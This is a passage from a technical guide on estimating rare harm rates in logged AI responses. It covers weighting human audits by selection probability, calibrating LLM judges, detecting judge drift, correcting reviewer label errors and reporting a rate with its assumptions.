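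The case for using the combined procedure on sparse audits therefore rests partly on analogy. If users are independent, each user's total can replace a single response in the theory for shrinking shares, and the effective number of audits becomes an effective number of audited users. This is a small change to the theory when no user has more than a modest number of responses. If all of a user's responses are kept in the same fold, the fitted models are independent of the totals they help to calculate. The selection model is the weak point, because no result shows how fast its errors shrink when reviewers choose a few dozen users and read everything those users received.

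The gap matters least when audits are spread thinly across users. In a random sample of 2,000 responses from the invented log, clustering by user raised the variance by only 2%, so theory for independent responses is nearly right for that log's rate. The gap matters most for complaint histories, where 50 decisions account for all 2,000 audits. If the selection probabilities are known, the gap closes for the estimate itself, however strongly responses are correlated. Only the standard error then depends on having enough audited users.

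## Checking the assumptions and the human labels

If nobody recorded the selection probabilities, a valid interval depends on assumptions about how reviewers chose the responses, and analysts can test only some of these from the log. They can check which kinds of response reviewers never read, and whether the weights restore the right mix of recorded features. They need new human labels to check whether harm influenced the choice among responses with the same record, or whether the reviewers' labels were right. Song and colleagues advise analysts to run diagnostics but to justify the main assumptions from the study's design and outside knowledge.

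### Audit rates by type of response

The simplest check is a table with a row for each combination of recorded features, such as topic, language and judge label, showing the number of responses and the share that reviewers audited. A large group with no audits suggests that overlap fails there, though a small group can lack audits by chance. In the best split of 2,000 audits, reviewers audit 0.18% of unflagged responses, so a group of 500 unflagged responses would have no audits 41% of the time, and a group of 1,700 would have none 5% of the time.

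Song and colleagues also suggest comparing labelled and unlabelled data one feature at a time, for instance by dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation. This can miss a combination that nobody audited. Reviewers may have read many Portuguese responses and many medical ones, but no medical responses in Portuguese. The table would reveal that gap, but not one that depends on a feature missing from the log. If the review software can't open conversations with images, and the log doesn't record images, every row may look well covered even though nobody audited a conversation with an image.

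### Testing the weights on a known average

Weights that work for harm should also work for other quantities. Suppose the company runs a second judge on the whole log and leaves its score, g, out of the outcome and selection models. The company knows the true average of g, so it can check whether the weighted audits recover it:

Σ Rᵢgᵢ/π̂ᵢ ÷ Σ Rᵢ/π̂ᵢ ≈ (1/N) × Σ gᵢ

In the earlier medical example, half of the audits of unflagged responses were medical, but the fitted selection model implied 30%. Suppose the second judge's score averages 0.30 for medical responses and 0.10 for the rest, which makes the true average 0.120. The weighted audits would give an average of 0.141. With 1,752 audits and a standard deviation of 0.15 within each topic, the gap between the two averages is nearly five standard errors, so the company would know that its weights were wrong.

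The score has to be left out of the models because some methods, including Riesz loss, force the weighted audits to match the log on the features those methods use. A match on one of those features is therefore not evidence that the weights are right.

This check can easily miss cases where harmful responses were more likely to be audited than harmless ones. In the example where reviewers audited one in 100 of the unflagged harmful responses and one in 1,000 of the harmless ones, the 997 audits contained four harmful responses, compared with 0.4 expected under random sampling. Even if the second judge gave harmful responses an average score of 0.80, the extra harmful responses would raise the average score in the audits by only 0.0025, about half a standard error.

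### Comparing the estimate with a small random audit

A random audit can detect selection on the harm itself, because the company knows every selection probability, but a small audit will often miss it. Suppose reviewers chose which responses to audit, and the resulting estimate is 0.40% when the true rate is 0.20%. In 500 random responses, the company should expect two harmful ones if the estimate is right and one at the true rate, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two rates reliably. In 6,000 random responses, the expected numbers are 24 and 12, and the company would have about a 77% chance of rejecting the estimate at the 5% level.

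Agreement between a small random audit and the estimate is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. If the same reviewers label both sets, the comparison also can't reveal mistakes they make in both.

### Calibration that may not carry over

A company that tests many models would like to calibrate its judge once and reuse the result. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a way to do this in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They use a small set of trusted labels to learn a curve, f, that turns judge scores into predicted labels. In the basic version, the predicted label never falls as the score rises. Their recommended version drops that restriction and also accounts for response length, since judges often favour long answers. For each new system, they collect another 50 to 200 trusted labels, Y, and test whether the average difference between trusted and predicted labels, Y − f, is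 zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate or decline to report a rate for that system.

Their main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems built on Llama models: the original system, the same system with a different random seed, one with a larger model, one with a modified system prompt, and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people, so the experiment tests the statistical method rather than how well a judge predicts human labels.

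The 95% intervals from raw judge scores contained the true average in none of 50 repetitions. With calibration, intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact still had coverage of only 15% to 52%, because most of the uncertainty came from fitting the curve to few labels. Coverage rose to about 95% when Landesberg and Narayan added the average error on held-out labels, as in cross-fitted PPI, and refitted the curve in every bootstrap resample. These coverage figures exclude the unhelpful system, which failed the carry-over test, with predicted quality 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three new systems passed.

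A gap of 0.31 is easy to detect, but a change in the rate of a rare harm is much harder. If a new model's harm rate is 0.40% and the calibrated judge predicts 0.20%, an audit of 200 random responses will find no harmful ones 45% of the time, so a pass would be very weak evidence that the prediction is right. Landesberg and Narayan also warn that errors in different subgroups can cancel out in the average. They suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately, which would need even more labels.

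The calibration set also needs the right mix of labels. In a separate test on human preferences, calibrated scores gave intervals about a ninth as wide as the Rogan–Gladen estimator's. But when the researchers changed one label's share of the calibration set from about half to 30% or 70%, the calibrated estimate was off by 14 percentage points, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate was off by less than one point.

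### Importance weights that looked healthy

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the new systems without generating new responses. They gave more weight to the original system's logged responses that the new system would have been more likely to write. This technique, called importance weighting, has the same structure as weighting audits by selection probabilities.

At first, a few responses had nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual number of responses for every system except the repeat of the original. Smoothing the weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the method put pairs of systems in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

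The effective sample size measures how even the weights are, so it can be high even when the log lacks responses like those the new systems write. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses resembled what the new systems typically wrote, and smoothing could not add the missing ones. The probabilities used to compute the weights were also unreliable. Even for the repeat of the original system, the effective sample size before smoothing was 26%, when it should have been close to 100%.

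Audit weights can fail in the same way. If nobody audits Portuguese responses and the selection model ignores language, every audit in an otherwise random sample gets a weight of about 500. The effective number of audits is then 2,000, the maximum, even though the sample contains no information about Portuguese responses. Capping extreme weights would also raise the effective number without adding information.

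### Changes in the judge, the policy or the traffic

Even if every check succeeds, the results apply only to the period of the audits. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human policy, and notes that changes in users' behaviour or in the policy can cause it.

The judge may also change without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, detects this by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Because the examples and their labels never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge. In one test, switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 examples and one re-scored for every five new responses, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on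 one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 examples, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

Li used a betting method similar to that of Gao and colleagues to limit false alarms from repeated checks. On the first dataset, an ordinary significance test repeated after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

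A few hundred examples are too few to detect a drop in specificity of 0.1 percentage points, which matters when the judge labels rare harms. The company can instead rerun the current judge on 100,000 stored responses and compare the new labels with the old ones. That drop would produce about 100 extra flags, which the company can find without human labels. Neither method can detect a change in traffic, because the stored responses stay the same.

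The company needs fresh audits for traffic. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people rate about 300 texts a week, sampled from each of the judge's possible decisions and weighted towards new items. Agreement stayed within the expected range throughout the system's online test, but the reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement score would not have revealed. If the company split 300 weekly audits of the invented log evenly between flagged and unflagged responses, it would find, on average, about 36 harmful responses a week among the flagged ones and 0.06 among the unflagged ones. It could therefore track the judge's precision, but not how much harm the judge misses.

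How much of an old audit the company can reuse depends on what changed:

| Change | What the company can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New judge, same log | Human labels and original selection probabilities | Run the new judge on the whole log and the audited responses |
| New policy, same log | The audited sample and its selection probabilities | Label the audited responses again under the new policy |
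| New traffic or a new model | Old audits, for planning and for training an outcome model | Draw and label new audits |

After a change in traffic, old audits can be used to estimate the new harm rate only if responses with the same record have the same harm rate in both periods. Without audits from the new period, this assumption can't be tested. After a policy change, reviewers may also keep applying the old rules out of habit. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* notes that policies change frequently and that retraining every group of annotators after each revision costs too much.

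### Errors in the human labels

The methods so far treat the reviewers' labels as correct. For a rare harm, even very good reviewers can distort the estimate. If the true harm rate is 0.20% and reviewers wrongly call one in 1,000 harmless responses harmful, a random audit of 2,000 responses will contain about two such mistakes, and the estimated rate will average 0.30%. More audits by the same reviewers would not correct this.

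Reviewers often disagree about difficult cases. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.55 between annotators deciding whether prompts were harmful, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The prompts were deliberately borderline, so agreement on ordinary traffic should be higher. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models also gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of examples in the BeaverTails dataset, and argues that people would probably disagree more.

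A majority vote removes independent slips but not mistakes that reviewers share. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, deal with shared mistakes by sending some of the audits to an expert. Let A be the expert's label, V = 1 if the expert reviewed the response, and η the known probability of expert review for an audited response. A model h predicts A from the reviewers' labels and the recorded features. Each response then contributes

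m̂ + R(h − m̂)/π + RV(A − h)/(πη)

and the estimate is the average over the log. The second term corrects the outcome model using the ordinary audits, and the third corrects the reviewers using the expert.

In simulations, people audited 10% of 50,000 items, and the expert checked a quarter of those, choosing items more often when two reviewers disagreed on them. About 43% of items were positive. The 95% intervals for that share contained the true value 69% of the time with one reviewer's labels and 57% with the majority label. Coverage was 94% with only the expert's labels and 95% with the full method, which gave intervals 11% narrower than the expert's labels alone. When the judge and reviewers were much less accurate and the expert checked fewer items, the reviewers' labels added almost no precision.

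The method requires an expert to check some responses on which the reviewers agree, which is expensive for rare harms. In the best split, if the expert checks one in ten of the unflagged audits that both reviewers called harmless, each check represents 5,670 responses, and finding one harmful response adds almost 0.57 percentage points to the estimate. A company can more easily have the expert check every response that a reviewer called harmful, about 60 in that design. This removes the reviewers' false alarms but not their misses. The expert's errors remain in either case, as Chew and Williams acknowledge.

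*Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations* (Nakamura, 2025) uses two or more reviewers and no expert labels for the main estimate. Two reviewers' yes-or-no labels give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the harm rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. If the data contain two groups with different harm rates, and each reviewer's error rates are the same in both groups, there are six proportions and six unknowns, so the error rates can be calculated.

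This works only if, among texts with the same true label, the reviewers' mistakes are independent of one another and unrelated to the text. Quoted slurs and crime fiction are likely to mislead several reviewers in the same way, which would violate both conditions. Nakamura attributes most violations to vague instructions and proposes testing the conditions with about 100 texts that the researchers label themselves. In a harm log, those texts would have to include many flagged responses, since 100 random ones would probably contain no harm.

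### Competing definitions of harm

Some disagreements are about the policy and have no correct answer until the company chooses a definition. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, had three language models label the same texts under competing published definitions of six concepts. Switching definitions changed 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels on average, depending on the concept and model. Rewording a definition while keeping its meaning changed 1.4% to 22.2%.

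The definition of hate speech had a large effect on the measured rate, even though only 2.9% to 5.0% of labels changed, the smallest share for any harm, because few of the texts counted as hate speech under any definition. One model, Gemma 4, labelled between 0.3% and 2.8% of the 600 texts as hate speech, depending on the definition. Two companies could therefore report very different harm rates for identical traffic and both be right under their own policies.

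Small revisions to a definition can also change the measured rate. When the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests, stopped counting labour strikes, the share of texts that the models labelled as protests fell by 1.7 to 8.5 percentage points. Mamaev and colleagues studied labels from models, not people, and did not measure their accuracy. They also let the models answer that a text contained too little information to decide, and recommend reporting how such answers are counted. In a log with a harm rate of 0.2%, counting another 0.2% of responses as harmful because reviewers could not decide would double the rate.

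### What a reported rate should state

A reported harm rate should come with enough detail for readers to recompute the interval and judge its assumptions. Song and colleagues recommend describing the prediction model, justifying the assumptions, and showing an estimate from the human labels alone for comparison. For audits of a log, that comparison should use the same selection weights. A report on the invented log might contain the following:

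| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of the 1,000,000 responses logged in March that are harmful under version 3 of the policy; undecided cases count as harmless |
| Estimate | 0.16%, with a 95% interval from 0.13% to 0.38% |
| Selection rule | Random draws within the flagged and unflagged groups; reviewers read every response drawn |
| Audits | 248 flagged and 1,752 unflagged |
| Harmful finds | 60 flagged and none unflagged |
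| Clusters | About 1,900 users audited; the harmful responses came from 52 of them |
| Smallest selection probability | 0.18%, for unflagged responses |
| Sensitivity range | Not needed for selection, because the draw was random; with reviewers choosing the responses, 0.07% to 0.69% for Γ = 2 |
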